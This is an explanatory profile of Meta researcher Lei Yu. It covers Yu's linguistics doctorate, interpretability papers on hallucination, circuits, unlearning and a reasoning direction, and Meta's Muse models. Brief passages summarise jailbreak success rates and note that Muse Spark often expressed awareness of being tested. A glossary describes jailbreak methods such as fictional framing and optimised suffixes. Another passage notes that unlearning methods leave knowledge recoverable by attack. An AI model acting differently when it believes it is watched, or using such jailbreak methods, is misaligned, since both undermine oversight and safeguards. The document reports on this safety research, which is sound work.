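# Lei Yu: from computational linguistics in Toronto to language-model research at Meta

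## Who is Lei Yu, and what is Yu's job at Meta?

Lei Yu, who also goes by Jade Yu, is a computer scientist at Meta who works on large language models. These are programs that learn from enormous amounts of text to continue a passage word by word, and they can now answer questions, write software and carry out tasks. Yu's doctorate at the University of Toronto was about how people extend existing words to new meanings. In 2024, Yu and colleagues at Meta developed a way to train models to keep refusing harmful requests even when attackers try to make them comply.

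In June 2026, Yu's website listed their job as research scientist in the Fundamental AI Research team (FAIR), part of Meta Superintelligence Labs, the division that develops Meta's language models. Much of the job is training models, and Yu contributes to the later training stages of Muse, Meta's current family of models. A language model first learns to predict the next word across a vast body of text. Engineers then train it on smaller, better-chosen material ("mid-training") and finally use example answers and rewards to make it useful ("post-training").

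Within those stages Yu concentrates on agentic reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task of many steps with tools such as a code editor or a command line, a program scores the result, and training makes the steps that led to high scores more likely. Yu lists three areas and the benchmarks that go with them:

- **Coding:** SWE-Bench asks a model to repair a real fault in a software project, and Terminal Bench sets it jobs at a command line.
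- **Automated research:** MLE-Bench enters the model in past machine-learning competitions, where it has to build and train a predictor itself.
- **Tool use:** Claw-Eval and ClawBench test work in the style of OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that acts through a user's own applications.

Yu also leads and conducts research projects on reinforcement learning for very long tasks, reasoning over images as well as text, safety post-training (teaching a trained model to refuse what it should), and ways to reduce false statements.

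Yu's job extends beyond safety, which is one of several research topics. Yu describes the work on Muse entirely in terms of what the models can do. On the 2026 page, Yu lists "AI Safety and Alignment" last of five interests, whereas in a CV from December 2024 Yu put the safety and trustworthiness of generative AI first. The order of a list on a personal page is weak evidence, but it is consistent with the job description. Yu does not say whether the safety research contributes to Muse.

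### The Muse models and Meta's safety report

Meta released Muse Spark, the first model of the family, in April 2026. *Introducing Muse Spark* describes it as a reasoning model that handles images as well as text, uses tools and can coordinate several agents. Later releases were closer to Yu's field. In July, Meta released a version that *Introducing Muse Spark 1.1* describes as built for agentic tasks, with large gains in coding and in operating a computer.

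Three more followed in the autumn. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) introduced what the company called its most capable models. Days later, Meta published *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) and released the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, so that others could run it themselves. The model has 816 billion parameters, of which 42 billion are active at a time. In November, *Introducing Our Smallest, Most Efficient Model* (2026) presented the newest, Muse Ember, as a cheap model for the tool calls and coding subtasks that agents repeat all day.

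In September 2026, Meta also gave the name "Muse" to a personal assistant that runs on its own virtual machine in Meta's cloud, as Axios reported in *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). Yu's description, from June 2026, mentions the "Muse model family" but no particular release. Muse Spark was the only model in the family that Meta had announced by then, so Yu probably had a part in the later ones, but this is undocumented.

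Meta described its safety testing of the first model, Muse Spark, in the *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* of April 28, 2026. The report covers three kinds of catastrophic risk: chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and loss of human control over AI. It also covers attacks on the model's safeguards, traits such as honesty and flattery, and ordinary content rules. Meta judged that without safeguards Muse Spark probably reached the company's "high risk" category for chemistry and biology. It added refusals and monitoring, judged the remaining risk acceptable, and released the model. Apollo Research, an outside testing organisation, found that Muse Spark expressed awareness of being tested at a higher rate than any model Apollo had examined before.

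Results were mixed on jailbreaks, which are inputs altered to get past a model's refusals. When another language model adapted its attack over several turns, 44.6% of harmful requests succeeded against Muse Spark, compared with 37.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, 31.7% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and 81.7% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Muse Spark did best of the four on requests for help with cyberattacks, at 9.0% compared with 31.7% or more for the others. It did worst of the four on AgentHarm, a test of harmful tasks that take several steps with tools, complying with 26.0% compared with 8.2% to 21.6% for the others. Meta treated the agent tests as a baseline for the future because most of them assumed access to users' connected tools, which Muse Spark did not have at the time.

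Yu's training work aims to raise scores on MLE-Bench, which Meta also uses as evidence about loss of control. Meta reasons that a model good enough at AI research could speed up AI development beyond people's ability to evaluate it. Muse Spark scored 15.8, against 18.6 for GPT-5.4, 40.7 for Gemini and 52.0 for Claude, though Meta's staff read through the runs and suspected that Gemini and Claude had recalled winning solutions in some competitions. A company that wants capable research agents has reason both to raise the score and to watch it as a warning sign, but raising it is capability work, regardless of any work Yu does on safety.

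Meta credits the report to its Preparedness & Red Teaming & Alignment Team and its AI Security Team. Yu lists no work for either team, and the report is not evidence of any work by Yu on Muse's safety.

### Education and earlier posts

Yu studied computer science and statistics at McGill University in Montreal from September 2016 to May 2019. From May to December 2018, they were a research assistant at Mila, a Montreal machine-learning institute, where they worked on automatic text summarization under Jackie Cheung. Cheung co-authored a 2024 paper with Yu on false statements by language models.

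Yu moved to Toronto in September 2019 for a master's degree. Yang Xu supervised Yu's doctorate, which ran from January 2021 to January 2025. Xu directs the Cognitive Lexicon Laboratory, which aims to explain how speakers with a finite vocabulary express an unlimited range of ideas, according to Xu's description on a University of Toronto page. Yu's doctoral papers are part of that research.

From August 2023 Yu also worked with groups elsewhere, first with Yue Dong's at the University of California, Riverside. In September Yu began collaborating with Marco Baroni's group at Universitat Pompeu Fabra in Barcelona and joined a Google Research project that ran until January 2024. Yu started working with Mor Geva's group at Tel Aviv University that January. Yu's July 2024 CV also lists a collaboration with Microsoft Research in Montreal that summer, but the December CV does not.

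Yu interned at FAIR from June to November 2024, hosted by Nicola Cancedda. The internship led to the refusal method, ReFAT, which Yu, Do and colleagues (2024) described in *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*. Yu gave different start dates in different documents. In a CV from March 2024, Yu listed the internship as starting that month, at Meta in London, with a different project. In July, Yu wrote only "Summer 2024". June is the better date because Yu gave it in December, after the internship had ended, and again the next year.

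Yu did a second internship, at Google Research, from December 2024 to February 2025, and gives May 2025 as the start of the permanent job at Meta. That date comes from a résumé Yu put online in April, when the job was still in the future. The 2026 website confirms the job but not its start date. Yu turned towards agents before joining Meta's staff. In the same résumé, Yu labels the FAIR internship "LLM Alignment", the Google one "LLM Agents" and the Meta post "AI Agent and World Modeling" (a world model predicts how an environment will respond to an action).

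### Papers and public statements since May 2025

Yu has no known papers first released after May 2025. The latest dated works on Yu's own list, as of November 2025, are two preprints from March 2025. Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025) wrote *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations* with Cancedda, who hosted the FAIR internship. Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) wrote *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, with Yu as one of two corresponding authors. This second paper was published at a conference in July 2025, after Yu's move, but the preprint lists Yu's affiliation as Toronto.

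A possible exception is an article on *Infinite Mixture Chaining*, which extends Yu's doctoral work on word meaning. It is listed between the two preprints, which suggests that it dates from 2025, though the month is unclear. Companies often don't disclose how they train commercial models, so a short list of recent papers is a poor guide to how much research Yu does.

Yu's own list of publications shows which newer papers are Yu's, which is otherwise hard to tell because many researchers share the name. The *Lei Yu* page in dblp, a large computer science bibliography, points to 18 other researchers called Lei Yu, one of them at Google DeepMind. It includes Yu's papers in an unassigned list, alongside studies of jute pests and bone age. The *Lei Yu* page in the ACL Anthology, an archive of research on language and computing, belongs to someone else, though it includes a 2026 paper on removing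 toxic text from training data that a reader could easily mistake for Yu's.

Yu's website and CVs contain no statement on AI risk or governance. In November 2025, the site's talk and blog pages still had only the template's sample entries, though Yu gave conference talks in 2021, 2022 and 2023, all on word meaning. The June 2026 page is the latest evidence of Yu's job at Meta, and no later job change has been found.

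### Terms for the research

Yu's safety papers are mostly about what happens inside a language model between the question and the answer. The model splits text into short pieces and passes them through a stack of layers, often several dozen. At each layer, it represents each piece as a list of numbers, usually thousands long, called a **hidden state**. The word "bank" has different hidden states in "river bank" and "savings bank" because the model mixes in information from the neighbouring word. Each layer adds to the hidden state it receives, and the running sum is called the **residual stream**.

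A hidden state is also a point in a space with one dimension for each number in the list. A **direction** (or linear feature) is a line in that space along which one property varies. If harmfulness has a direction, a request for bomb-making instructions lies further along it than a request for a bread recipe. Researchers can test for a direction by moving hidden states along it and checking whether the model's behaviour changes. Ji, Yu and colleagues report a direction for how unsure a model's wording sounds.

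The **difference in means** is a simple way to find a direction. Take a set $A$ of harmful requests and a set $B$ of harmless ones, record the hidden state $h(x)$ of every request $x$ at the same layer, average each set, and subtract:

$$r = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{x \in A} h(x) \; - \; \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{x \in B} h(x)$$

Suppose hidden states had only two numbers, and the harmful requests averaged (5, 2) and the harmless ones (1, 2). The difference is (4, 0), so the averages differ only in the first number. Averaging cancels out whatever varies in the same way within both sets, such as topic or length. But it can't remove a difference that accompanies the intended one, so if every harmful request were also longer, $r$ would partly measure length.

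**Fine-tuning** is further training of a trained model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. A developer might pair several thousand harmful requests with polite refusals and adjust the model's weights until it tends to produce the refusals. This change lasts, whereas pushing a hidden state along a direction affects only the current answer and doesn't change the weights.

A **hallucination** is a false statement that a model presents as fact. For example, a model asked where a little-known painter was born may name a plausible but wrong town as confidently as it would name the capital of France.

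A **jailbreak** is an input altered so that a model answers a harmful request it would otherwise refuse. For example, a model that refuses to explain how to make a poison may comply if the question is written as dialogue for a novel, or if it is followed by a seemingly meaningless string that an attacker's program found by trial and error.

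## What did Yu study as a doctoral student in Toronto?

Yu studied how people put existing words to new uses, and whether a program can predict such uses or produce sensible ones. For example, English speakers used "store" for food long before they used it for electricity or passwords, and "face" meant a part of the body before it also meant an expression or the front of an object. Yu's models had to predict changes like these from a word's existing meanings.

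Yu's supervisor, Yang Xu, looks for principles that apply both to the history of languages and to how children learn to speak, according to Xu's University of Toronto page. Yu's papers are mostly about adult language, past and present. Web searches did not turn up Yu's thesis or its title, so the papers are the best guide to its argument.

### Chaining

Several of these papers build on **chaining**, a theory that the linguist George Lakoff set out in 1987. In this theory, a word gains a new sense that resembles one it already has, and the new sense can lead to others. After enough steps, the oldest and newest senses may have little in common.

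To test this with a program, researchers need to measure how similar two meanings are. They represent each word or sense by an **embedding**, a list of numbers usually computed from the text in which the word appears. If two embeddings are close together, the meanings are probably similar. A language model's hidden states are also embeddings.

There are two common ways to measure how close a new meaning $q$ is to a word with existing uses $s_1, \dots, s_n$. The prototype model averages the existing uses into one point, $\bar{s}$, and measures the distance $d$ to that point. The exemplar model compares $q$ with every use separately and then averages the results:

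$$\text{prototype: } e^{-d(q,\,\bar{s})} \qquad\qquad \text{exemplar: } \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{-d(q,\,s_i)}$$

Since $e^{-d}$ shrinks quickly with distance, one very similar use can count for more in the exemplar model than many dissimilar ones.

In *Predicting emergent linguistic compositions through time*, Yu and Xu (2021) compared the two models on English phrases from 1850 to 2000. For each decade, the models predicted which verbs would start to appear with which nouns. The prototype model predicted "wear a supercomputer" because "supercomputer" was slightly closer to the average of things people wear than to the average of things they store something in. The exemplar model correctly predicted "store in a supercomputer" because "computer" was already in use with that verb. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the exemplar model scored 0.686 at predicting verbs from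 text alone and 0.878 when it also had photographs and common-sense facts. The prototype model scored 0.815 with all three. The photographs were modern, and so were the facts, except those about words not yet in use, so the models had some information from later decades.

In *Infinite Mixture Chaining*, a January 2025 article that grew out of a 2022 conference paper, Yu and Xu proposed having the model group a word's uses into clusters. This compromise takes less memory than storing every use and keeps more detail than a single average.

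### How a noun becomes a verb

English speakers use nouns as verbs when they google a flight, bike to school or referee a game. In *Noun2Verb*, Yu and Xu (2022) modelled how speakers produce new verbs of this kind and how listeners understand them. They started from a 1979 study by the linguists Eve and Herbert Clark, who argued that such verbs depend on speaker and listener sharing enough knowledge for the listener to work out the meaning.

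The model has a listener module and a speaker module, both small neural networks. One of the Clarks' examples, "the boy porched the newspaper", passes through them as follows:

1. **The phrase.** The input is the new verb and its object, "porch" and "newspaper". The model ignores the rest of the sentence.
2. **The relation.** The listener module chooses among eight relations between the noun and the action. In "carpet the floor", the carpet is the thing that someone puts somewhere. In "porch the newspaper", the porch is where something ends up, which gives the paraphrase "to ___ the newspaper on the porch".
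3. **The ordinary verb.** The listener module gives each verb that could fill the gap a probability. "Dropped", "left" and "threw" came out on top, and these were also the three that people chose.
4. **The rest of the scene.** A newspaper delivery also involves someone who delivers it, and the phrase alone may not mention that person. The full model has a hidden variable for such background, which it learns without labels. This helps it distinguish "carpet the floor" from "blanket the bed", which have the same kind of paraphrase.
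5. **The way back.** The speaker module receives the inferred meaning and tries to recover "porch the newspaper".

The last step allows the model to learn from phrases that nobody has paraphrased. If the listener module infers a poor meaning, the speaker module is less likely to recover the phrase. Write $U$ for the phrase and $M$ for its meaning (the relation, the ordinary verb and the background). Let $p_l$ be the listener module's probabilities, $p_s$ the speaker module's, and $p_0$ the probabilities of meanings before anyone has said anything. For phrases without a paraphrase, training increases

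$$\mathbb{E}_{M \sim p_l(M|U)}\big[\log p_s(U \mid M)\big] \; - \; D\big[\,p_l(M \mid U)\,\|\,p_0(M)\,\big]$$

The first term is high when the speaker module can recover the phrase from the meanings to which the listener module assigns high probability. The second subtracts a penalty for moving away from the starting probabilities. $D$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The expression never exceeds $\log p_s(U)$, the log probability that the speaker module produces the phrase at all. It reaches that limit only when both modules assign the same probabilities to the phrase's possible meanings. This is how Yu and Xu express the Clarks' idea of shared knowledge mathematically.

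For English, Yu and Xu took phrases from the Clarks' work, including some by children under seven, and searched a large body of web text for likely paraphrases. They made another 1,129 phrases, which had no paraphrases, by replacing nouns with related ones, such as "mail" with "email". Paid volunteers then judged the paraphrases or supplied better ones, which produced 744 English test phrases and 55 Chinese ones.

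The main competitor was BERT, a 2018 language model that learns by filling in missing words. Yu and Xu trained one copy of BERT as a listener and another as a speaker, with nothing shared between them. For "porch the newspaper", BERT gave "drop" the highest probability, but its next choices were "saw" and "wanted".

Noun2Verb's probabilities matched people's choices more closely than BERT's did. On English paraphrases, its average divergence from people's answers was 8.86 (in thousandths, where lower is better), compared with 13.75 for BERT. A baseline that used the most frequent paraphrase scored 11.41, which was also better than BERT. On the opposite task, producing a new verb from a meaning, Noun2Verb scored 21.7 and BERT 39.0.

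Noun2Verb's advantage was smaller in some of the other tests. When the correct paraphrases included some supplied by people, Noun2Verb was right 40.6% of the time and BERT 29.7%. When all the correct paraphrases came from the web search, BERT was slightly ahead, at 46.2% to 45.9%, although the paper's text describes Noun2Verb as the best in both cases. For children's phrases, the two models had almost the same divergence, 29.7 for Noun2Verb and 30.6 for BERT.

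The method also worked in Chinese, on a much smaller test. "To video with my friends" suggests filming in English but a video call in Chinese, and Noun2Verb ranked the right paraphrases highest in each case. Yu and Xu also tested whether it could predict verbs that emerged from nouns over the past two centuries, such as "phone" and "garage". It beat BERT in almost every decade, though BERT came closer in recent ones, perhaps because text from those decades is more like the modern text BERT was trained on.

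Noun2Verb could be inventive. After training on phrases such as "parrot my words", it produced "chimpanzee my gestures". But it failed where examples were rare or the meaning took more than one step to work out:

- **Rare relations:** Few English verbs of this kind describe taking something out of a place. For "mine the gold", the model suggested putting, burying or finding gold in the mine, and ranked "dig" 327th.
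- **Several steps of reasoning:** A child who wanted honey asked to "bee the cereal". The listener has to get from bees to honey and from honey to cereal, and the paraphrase templates have no place for honey.
- **Convention:** People say "drive to work", so they rarely say "car to work". The model has no way to rule out such phrases. Yu and Xu did not count this as a serious weakness, since "car to work" is still understandable.

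### Giving a word a new sense

*Noun2Verb* tested its approach against a trained language model, but Yu had already worked on combining linguistic rules with BERT. In *Inferring symmetry in natural language*, Tanchip, Yu and colleagues (2020) found that first training BERT to recognise a set of hand-chosen linguistic features made it better at predicting whether people think a sentence like "John met Mark" keeps its meaning when the names are swapped.

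In *Word Sense Extension* (2023), Yu and Xu applied chaining to a language model's own hidden states. They needed senses that were new to the model, but ordinary text already contains most of the senses in a dictionary, so they split words into two made-up ones. For example, "arrive" can mean reaching a place, coming to an event or reaching a conclusion. They picked one sense at random, such as reaching a conclusion, and replaced "arrive" with one made-up word wherever it had that sense and with another everywhere else. They then trained a model with BERT's design from scratch on the altered text, so nothing in its training data marked the two as the same word.

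In the test, the model receives a sentence such as "They finally ___ at a conclusion after a long debate", with the made-up word for the hidden sense in the gap. It has to choose which of 100 other made-up words could take on this meaning. The right answer here is the word for the other half of "arrive". Yu and Xu did this for 7,599 English words in about 1.47 million sentences from Wikipedia. A program labelled the senses, so some labels are probably wrong.

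The model scores each candidate by comparing hidden states with the prototype or exemplar method, using a measure of similarity called the dot product instead of distance. Yu and Xu then trained it further on 70% of the words and tested it on the other 30%. This extra training minimises

$$-\log \frac{\text{similarity to the right candidate}}{\text{total similarity to all candidates}}$$

and so changes the hidden states until senses that English tends to connect are closer together. For example, "grasp" connects holding an object with understanding an idea, and a model that has learned this connection should find it easier to extend "get" in the same way.

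Two baselines used the same kind of network without chaining. One ranked the candidates by how likely each was to fill the gap, regardless of the intended meaning. The other put each candidate into the sentence and compared its hidden state with that of the original made-up word. The table shows how often each method ranked the right candidate first.

| Method | Before the extra training | After the extra training |
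|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Substitution in the sentence | 14.0% | 25.6% |
| Filling the gap | 16.3% | 29.0% |
| Chaining, prototype | 21.5% | 35.8% |
| Chaining, exemplar | 29.2% | 37.8% |

Every method except random choice improved after training on other words, which suggests that different words gain new senses in similar ways. But the scores partly reflect easy cases, because WordNet, the dictionary Yu and Xu used, makes such fine distinctions that a "new" sense was sometimes almost the same as an old one. The baselines' scores before the extra training may also contain an error. The paper's second measure, the average of one divided by the right answer's rank, can never be lower than the share of cases in which the right answer ranked first, but it is lower for both baselines.

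For "cell" in the sense of a prison room, the exemplar method ranked the right candidate second out of 100, while the gap-filling baseline ranked it 63rd. Chaining worked less well when the new sense was far from the old ones. For "grasp" in the sense of understanding, the exemplar method ranked the right candidate only 43rd.

The same training also helped programs work out which sense a word has in a given sentence. For this task, Yu and Xu used a version of BERT that had already learned from ordinary text, and they left the words whole. They gave it the extra training and built it into two existing systems. The stronger system's overall score rose from 78.8 to 80.1 out of 100. Its score rose more, from 67.8 to 71.5, on senses that never appeared in its own training examples. One of these was "full" in "full academic potential", where the improved system correctly chose "complete" over "containing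 as much as possible".

Too few senses had reliable dates for Yu and Xu to reproduce the order in which they emerged, so they hid senses at random. As a result, the model sometimes had to predict an old sense from a newer one. It also learned only from English, and other languages can extend words differently. Hungarian speakers, for example, tend to "fill" time rather than spend it.

### Metaphor

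Chaining looks for similar meanings, but a metaphor often connects things that have little in common. Yu (2023), in *Systematic word meta-sense extension*, tried to solve this with analogy. If people can grasp or get both objects and ideas, they should also be able to steal information as well as objects. For each word, Yu averaged its hidden states over sentences with one kind of meaning, did the same for the other kind, and took the difference. Yu then trained the model to make this difference similar across words, so that the step from objects to ideas would be about the same for "grasp" as for "get".

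The data covered 7,346 words and 50 pairs of broad categories, such as animals and food, which share words like "chicken" and "lamb". Analogy helped most with metaphors. For the pair that includes "waste food" and "waste time", it found the right word among 100 candidates 35.7% of the time, compared with 11.0% for ordinary chaining. Accuracy still fell as the two kinds of meaning became less alike.

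Yu also applied the training to existing language models, including Meta's seven-billion-parameter LLaMA. On a test of whether a figurative sentence implies a literal one, LLaMA's accuracy rose from 85.2% to 88.1% with analogy but fell to 81.0% with ordinary chaining. Yu suspected that chaining had pushed related meanings so close together that the model lost other information about the sentence. Analogy helped little with irony, and LLaMA still took "as joyful as a funeral" to mean that a place was joyful.

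## How did Yu move from word meaning to the inner workings of language models?

Yu changed subjects gradually between August 2023 and the summer of 2024, while still a doctoral student. Yu had already begun to study attacks on language models when the paper on metaphor appeared at a 2023 conference.

Yu's successive CVs show when the change happened. In the March 2024 CV, Yu described the work with Yue Dong's group at Riverside as research on how attacks on language models work inside the model. That work began ten months before the Meta internship, so Yu's interest in safety did not start at Meta. But the only paper with Dong listed in the CVs is about false statements, not attacks.

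With Marco Baroni's group, Yu studied how many dimensions a model's hidden states actually occupy and how that number relates to the linguistic information in them. The Google project used a language model's critique of a text as a reward signal in training, so Yu had worked on reinforcement learning well before the current job.

Yu's plan for the Meta internship changed between March and July 2024, though the host stayed the same. In the March CV, Yu expected to work on interpretable compression, which means shrinking a model in a way that people can follow. By July, Yu listed safety and robustness against attacks instead, along with reducing false statements. Yu's listed research interests also changed. Natural language processing came first in March but was gone by July, when safety and trustworthiness led the list. Neither CV includes a reason for these changes.

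The metaphor paper compared average hidden states using the same arithmetic as the difference in means, which Yu and others later used to find directions for refusal and reasoning. Yu had used hidden states to predict how people extend words, but now studied how those states produce a model's answers. This later work belongs to **mechanistic interpretability**, the study of which internal parts of a model produce a given behaviour.

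### Why models get facts wrong

Each layer of a language model combines **attention**, which moves information from one piece of the text to another, with a **multilayer perceptron** (MLP), which processes each piece separately. Earlier research suggested that models recall facts in two steps. Given "The capital city of Canada is", MLPs in the lower layers retrieve things the model associates with Canada, and attention in the upper layers then selects the one that completes the sentence.

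In *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Model Non-Factual Hallucinations* (2024), Yu, Cao and colleagues investigated which step fails when a model gets a fact wrong. They collected about 80,000 fill-in-the-blank questions and tested three models with six to seven billion parameters each. To see what a component contributes, they used the "logit lens", which treats the component's output as the model's final output and ranks words by how likely that output makes them.

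If the right answer ranked in the top 1% of the vocabulary in at least one MLP's output for the subject ("Canada"), they concluded that the model had retrieved the answer but failed to select it. Otherwise, they attributed the error to retrieval.

| Model | Questions answered correctly | Errors due to retrieval | Errors due to selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 49.7% | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| Pythia | 24.8% | 30.2% | 69.8% |
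| GPT-J | 26.6% | 67.3% | 32.7% |

These shares depend on the 1% cut-off, and the logit lens is only approximate, especially in early layers. So the team also tested the explanation by intervening in the model. They ran a question the model got wrong and recorded every component's output. They then added random noise to the subject's embedding and kept the cases where the noise made the model prefer the right answer. They swapped one component's output between the two runs and measured how the odds of the wrong answer changed. Lower-layer MLPs mattered most for retrieval errors, and upper-layer attention mattered most for selection errors.

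The noise made the model prefer the right answer in 55% of attempts for selection errors but only 14% for retrieval errors, which makes sense if the model had already retrieved the answer when it made a selection error. The paper also reports that models are less certain when they make retrieval errors, but in its own figures average uncertainty was lower for retrieval errors (4.54) than for selection errors (4.76).

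Yu and colleagues then tried to repair both steps by fine-tuning each model on questions it had got wrong. For a question $x$ with right answer $y$ and the model's wrong answer $y'$, they added this term to the usual training objective, which the training makes as small as possible:

$$-\sum_{l \in L_m} \log p_m^{(l)}(y \mid x) \; - \; \sum_{l \in L_a} \log \frac{p_a^{(l)}(y \mid x)}{p_a^{(l)}(y' \mid x)}$$

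Here $p_m^{(l)}$ and $p_a^{(l)}$ are the logit-lens probabilities for the MLP and attention outputs at layer $l$, and $L_m$ and $L_a$ are the layers chosen for repair. The left-hand sum pushes the MLPs to retrieve the right answer, while the right-hand sum pushes attention to give that answer a higher probability than the wrong one.

The repaired Llama 2 correctly answered 47.6% of reworded versions of questions people had typed into Google, compared with 41.8% after ordinary fine-tuning. It also kept 95.5% of the answers it had previously got right, compared with 82.3%. The advantage was smaller on TruthfulQA, a set of questions with plausible but false answers, where the scores were 48.2% and 44.1%. For Pythia, an existing method did slightly better than the repair on that test.

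The model still answered more than half of the reworded questions incorrectly, even though it had trained on the originals. Because every question in this test was a rewording of a training question, the results show that the method can correct known errors, but not that it makes a model truthful about things it was never corrected on.

### Finding the part of a model that does a task

If a model's recall of facts depends on particular components, it may be possible to isolate everything in the model that a task needs, which researchers call a **circuit**. In *Functional Faithfulness in the Wild* (2024), Yu, Niu and colleagues argued that a circuit should be able to do its task with the rest of the model switched off, and that circuits found by earlier methods often could not. They introduced a search method called DiscoGP and published a revised version of the study as *Sheaf Discovery with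 Joint Computation Graph Pruning and Flexible Granularity* (2025).

DiscoGP puts an on/off switch on every weight it searches and on every connection between components. Training normally works by small adjustments, which a switch with two positions doesn't allow. So the program keeps a continuous score behind each switch, rounds it to on or off when it runs the model, and makes its adjustments to the score. The model's weights stay as they are. The search minimises

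$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{fidelity}} + \lambda_c \, \mathcal{L}_{\text{complete}} + \lambda_s \, \mathcal{L}_{\text{sparse}}$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{fidelity}}$ is low when the circuit gives the same answers as the full model, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{complete}}$ is low when the model without the circuit performs no better than chance, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{sparse}}$ is low when few switches are on. The two $\lambda$ values set the relative weights of the three terms.

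The tests used GPT-2 small, an old and much-studied model. In one task, the model has to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary" rather than "John". DiscoGP found a circuit that was right every time using 1.79% of the model's weights and 2.03% of its connections. ACDC, an established automatic method, found one that used 2.45% of the connections and was right 51.6% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Across all the tasks, including grammar and factual questions, DiscoGP's circuits kept 93% to 100% of the model's performance with 1% to 7% of its weights and connections.

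The comparison is a little unfair to ACDC, which searches for the most influential connections and does not guarantee a circuit that works alone. Removing ACDC's circuit left the rest of the model at 50.6%, no better than guessing, so its connections were necessary for the task even though they were not sufficient on their own.

Researchers also disagree about how to remove a connection. ACDC replaces the signal with one from an altered sentence, whereas DiscoGP sets it to zero. Critics of zeroing say it puts the model in a state that never arises in normal use. Yu and colleagues reply that replacement removes too little. In the Mary and John task, the replacement signals had a similarity of 0.996 to the originals, where 1 means they point in exactly the same direction. Signals from an unrelated sentence scored 0.597. DiscoGP's circuit was still right every time in a gentler test, where removed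 connections carried an average signal instead of zero.

Circuits for different grammar tasks could be combined, and the combinations were right 80% to 100% of the time on each task. The circuits for factual questions also fit the two-step account of recall. They kept many MLP weights in the lower layers, and most of their upper-layer connections led from MLPs to attention.

A circuit that works may not be the one the full model relies on. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) defines "circuit non-uniqueness" as the case where two different circuits both preserve a model's accuracy on a task to within a small margin. Finding one of them then shows only one way the model's weights can do the task.

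### Testing whether a model has forgotten

Developers sometimes want to remove knowledge from a trained model, such as private or harmful information. This is called **unlearning**, and they usually test it by questioning the model. But a model that no longer answers may still have the knowledge, and an attacker might be able to recover it.

In work with Mor Geva's group, first released in 2024, Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025) proposed to look for the knowledge in the weights themselves. Their *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces* works as follows:

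1. **Find a trace.** The team takes lists of weights from a model's MLPs and ranks the words that each list favours. A list that favours "pawn", "bishop" and "checkmate", for instance, probably encodes chess. They call this a concept vector.
2. **Check that it matters.** They disrupt the vector and see whether the model gets worse at questions about that concept while still answering questions about others.
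3. **Apply an unlearning method.** This is further training or editing that is supposed to remove the concept.
4. **Compare.** They question the model as usual and also measure how much the concept vector has changed.

The resulting *ConceptVectors Benchmark* covers 285 concepts in two models, LLaMA2-7B-chat and OLMo-7B. Existing unlearning methods barely changed the concept vectors and mostly suppressed them while the model answered. When Hong and colleagues removed the vectors directly, the model lost the associated knowledge and became less vulnerable to attacks meant to recover it.

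An intact concept vector shows that the model still has knowledge of the concept, but erasing the vector doesn't prove that all of that knowledge is gone, because the model can also store it elsewhere. The benchmark also covers only concepts for which the team found a vector, and these may be easier to erase than knowledge spread across many weights.

Some of the same researchers later worked on erasure itself. *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models*, by Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues, breaks MLP vectors down into interpretable features and edits out those that belong to the unwanted concept. Yu is not a co-author of this paper.

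### A direction for reasoning and recall

A concept vector is a trace of one topic. In the March 2025 paper on reasoning and memorization, Hong and colleagues looked for something more general, a direction that separates questions a model has to work out, such as "What is the answer of (5+2)*3?", from questions it can answer from memory, such as "What is the capital city of the USA?"

They computed the difference between the mean hidden states for the two kinds of question in four families of models with seven to nine billion parameters. GPT-4o scored each question in one large exam-style benchmark from 0 (pure recall) to 1 (pure reasoning). Questions whose hidden states lay further along the direction tended to have higher scores, with rank correlations of 0.84 for Llama 3 and 0.75 for Mistral. Programming problems, which need both recall and reasoning, fell near the middle.

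The team tested whether the direction affects answers by adding a multiple of it to the hidden states, $h' = h + \alpha r$, with positive $\alpha$ for reasoning questions and negative $\alpha$ for recall. Performance rose in 22 of 24 combinations of model and dataset and stayed the same in the other two. Gemma 2 improved most, from 29.2% to 44.7% on the exam's reasoning questions, but the median gain was 2.2 percentage points. Someone also has to sort the questions by type beforehand, because the type determines the sign of $\alpha$.

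In another experiment, the team picked 184 questions that Llama 3 had answered wrongly and whose hidden states lay on the "wrong" side of the boundary. Steering raised accuracy from 0 to 21%, but this result is easier to overrate because the team had selected only wrong answers, so accuracy could not have fallen.

A test with altered mathematics problems is more informative. When the team pushed hidden states away from reasoning, accuracy fell more on problems with changed numbers than on the originals. A slight push even raised accuracy on the originals. Both results would make sense if the models had seen the originals in training and partly remembered the answers.

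Nabi (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Directions*, asked whether such a direction survives further training. Nabi ran 200 reasoning and 200 recall questions of similar length through Qwen3-0.6B, a much smaller model, before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics. Before the training, a single direction sorted 99.75% of the questions correctly, as many as a classifier that used all 1,024 numbers in the hidden state. Afterwards, a newly computed direction still sorted them almost perfectly, but it differed from the old one. The cosine between the two, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles, averaged 0.453 across layers and was as low as 0.173 in one layer.

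An average cosine of 0.453 corresponds to an angle of about 63 degrees. The direction changed a lot but still partly matches the old one, since two random directions in 1,024 dimensions would usually have a cosine within 0.06 of zero. Nabi tested only one small model and one trained version of it.

Nabi's controls also suggest that the direction may partly reflect topic, since mathematics problems and trivia questions use different vocabulary. A classifier that saw only which words a question contained, and none of the model's hidden states, sorted 96% of the questions correctly. The 2025 paper has some evidence against this explanation, because its direction also separated questions across subjects and languages (English and Chinese), and steering changed the models' accuracy. Nabi did no steering, so it is unknown whether the old direction would still have improved the retrained model's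 answers. Nabi advises measuring a direction again during training before relying on it.

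## What did Yu's internship at Meta find about refusal and false confidence?

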